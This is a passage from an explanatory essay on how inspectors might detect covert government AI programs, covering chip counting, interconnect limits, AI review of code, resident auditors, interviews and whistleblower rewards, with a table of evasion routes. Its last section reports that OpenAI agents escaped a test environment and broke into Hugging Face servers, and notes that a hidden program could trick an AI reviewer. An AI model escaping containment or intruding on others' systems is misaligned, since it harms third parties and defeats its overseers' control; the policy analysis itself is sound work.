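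Other proposed checks have the same problem. One would classify computing jobs by measurements such as power use, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a capable government is trying to fool the inspectors. They are more hopeful about limiting how much data can flow between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. It could then run a model that answers users' questions but could not take part efficiently in a large training run. This limit might enforce a ban on training, but it would not stop an intelligence agency from using a finished model to search for weaknesses in foreign networks.

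### Eight chips

Some important AI research needs very little computing power. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis of the technical innovations used in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to the analysis, about half of those innovations took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world.

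Eight H100-equivalents would be 0.0008 percent of the hypothetical developer's computing power, so no estimate of its total use could reveal them. Monitoring only the chips would miss much of the research a hidden program might do.

Counting chips still has some value, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need far more computing to learn which. Scher therefore proposes that inspectors review all training on large known clusters for methods they have not seen before. If a secret team developed a new method on a few chips and then used it on one of these clusters, the review might detect the method.

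But it would be simpler for a team inside a commercial developer to let its colleagues test the method openly as a commercial improvement, then adapt the finished model. The review would find a new method with an honest commercial explanation. Baker and colleagues also limit their proposals to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and a small fine-tuning project could stay well below that.

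### Reading the code and checking the chips

To learn what a project is for, inspectors would need to examine its code, data and plans. Scher suggests having an AI system screen all of a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents and report only possible violations, so that human inspectors would not see trade secrets. Companies already use similar tools to find bugs and security flaws. The difficult part is proving to a foreign inspector that the developer submitted everything and that nobody tricked or tampered with the AI system.

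Inspectors could also review training data, which may show a military purpose more clearly than the chips do. Researchers have proposed ways to confirm that a developer trained a model on the data it declares, but Scher says these methods need more work.

Vaynman and Volpe would expect developers to resist, because inspections of such a widely used technology reveal too much. Baker and colleagues answer this objection with hardware that would let inspectors run an agreed test on a secret model and receive only the result, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Britain's AI Security Institute has already used an early version in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. If the technology becomes secure enough, it could make inspections much less intrusive, but inspectors would still need a test with a clear answer. A program can more easily check whether a model helps users make a nerve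 agent than whether the developer improved the model's hacking skills for customers or for the NSA.

A check that runs on a developer's chips is only as trustworthy as the chips. Inspectors might look for hidden changes by comparing a scan of a chip's circuits with its published design, but the results could be hard to interpret. The Swiss army's examination of a Crypto AG cipher machine was inconclusive, and a chip has far more circuitry.

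Scher proposes another kind of design check for a treaty that restricts work on better AI chips. Three companies, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, sell the software that engineers use to design chips, and they could help inspectors find out who is using it for forbidden work. This would do little to detect a program running on a developer's ordinary Nvidia chips.

### Inspectors in the office

Full-time auditors could work inside AI developers. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests something similar for AI companies. A resident auditor would learn what is normal at the company, hear about reorganizations and notice which teams have stopped talking to their colleagues. The American scientists who visited Dimona did not have this opportunity because they came for only a day at a time.

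An auditor could still miss a project run by three people with ordinary access to the chips. An auditor from the developer's own government would also be useless if that government were running the program, so inspectors would have to come from abroad or from an international body.

Inspectors could interview staff separately, which might reveal contradictions in a cover story. The chemical weapons treaty already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff. Scher suggests that a researcher's home government might supervise the interview to prevent misconduct by the inspectors. If that government were hiding the program, the researcher would find it hard to speak freely in front of its supervisor.

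Another proposal is to have at least five employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is going on. This would be cheap, but Scher expects it to fail against a highly competent adversary. Four of the five could also sign honestly because they didn't know about the research, as most of the staff at Vector, the Soviet virus institute, might have done.

The methods that depend on people are mostly ready to use. Most of the technical ones are not:

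| Method | How ready it is | How a hidden program might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at known sites | Possible now, with access | Use chips that the developer openly owns |
| Rerunning logged jobs | Needs computers both sides trust and better protection against faked records | Describe a military job as a commercial one |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Need development; Scher and Thiergart thought one related design might take under two years | Disguise the work or tamper with the device |
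| Security features built into chips | Some exist, but are probably hackable | Alter the chip or its software |
| AI review of code | Similar tools exist for other purposes | Withhold code or trick the reviewer |
| Resident auditors | Need no new technology | Keep the team small and its work ordinary-looking |
| Interviews and signed statements | Possible now | Lie, or offer only staff who don't know |
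| Reporting channels for insiders | Possible now | Tell few people and choose loyal ones |

Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about known data centers than about secret ones. They argue that if constant monitoring left any doubt about a facility, inspectors could shut it down. A shutdown makes sense under a treaty that halts dangerous AI development, but no government would agree to close its leading AI company because an inspector could not identify a customer.

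### Insiders

Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find covert AI projects. The Biopreparat case supports this, since Pasechnik could explain equipment whose purpose outsiders could only guess at. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, because the chance that someone talks depends on how many people know and how loyal they are.

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know about a program and how likely each is to talk. Suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of revealing it in any year. If 30 people know, the number cleared to know the real purpose of Vector, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one will talk within ten years. If five people know, the chance is 40 percent. If 30 people know but each has only a 0.1 percent chance of talking in a year, it is about 26 percent. These rates are invented, but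 they show why a government would vet its staff carefully, and why rewards and protection for people who come forward might be worth paying for.

Scher recommends secure channels for informants, including anonymous ones, and suggests copying the reward program of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission. The commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI version would need a different source of money, because exposing a secret government program would not produce a fine to share. Large rewards would also attract people who make up claims, as Curveball did, so someone would have to check whether each informant had access to the project.

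Asylum probably matters more than money to someone in a closed state. Scher suggests extending it to the informant's family, whom a government could otherwise punish. The CIA did this for Chang Hsien-yi when it brought him and his family out of Taiwan. American employees would need protection too, since they could go to prison for revealing classified work to a foreign inspector.

Leaders could also order their staff to report secret projects. In 1973 CIA Director James Schlesinger told all his employees to report any activities outside the agency's charter. An order like that could expose a program subordinates had started on their own, but not one the leaders wanted.

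### The dismissals at OpenAI

Staff at American AI developers already talk to some outside experts, and a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how risky that can be. In July, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and METR published its report in late August.

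On 1 October the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company alleged they had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation.

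The three researchers published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Korbak wrote separately that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

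OpenAI replied the next day that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not say what the three had disclosed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

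An outsider cannot tell which account is right without those details. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even to an evaluator it has hired, and an evaluator's questions can also lead an employee to say more than managers would like. The researchers said that OpenAI's account of the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Whichever side was right, OpenAI's staff may well have become more careful, because people whose work involved talking to outsiders had lost their jobs over it and the public explanation did not make the limit clear.

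But the researchers could also answer the company publicly, under their own names, within about a week of the dismissals. The month before, a researcher at Anthropic had publicly warned that AI could escape human control, and American lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). An employee can give such a general warning without revealing a confidential project, but exposing a hidden state program would require the kind of details that OpenAI accused its researchers of mishandling.
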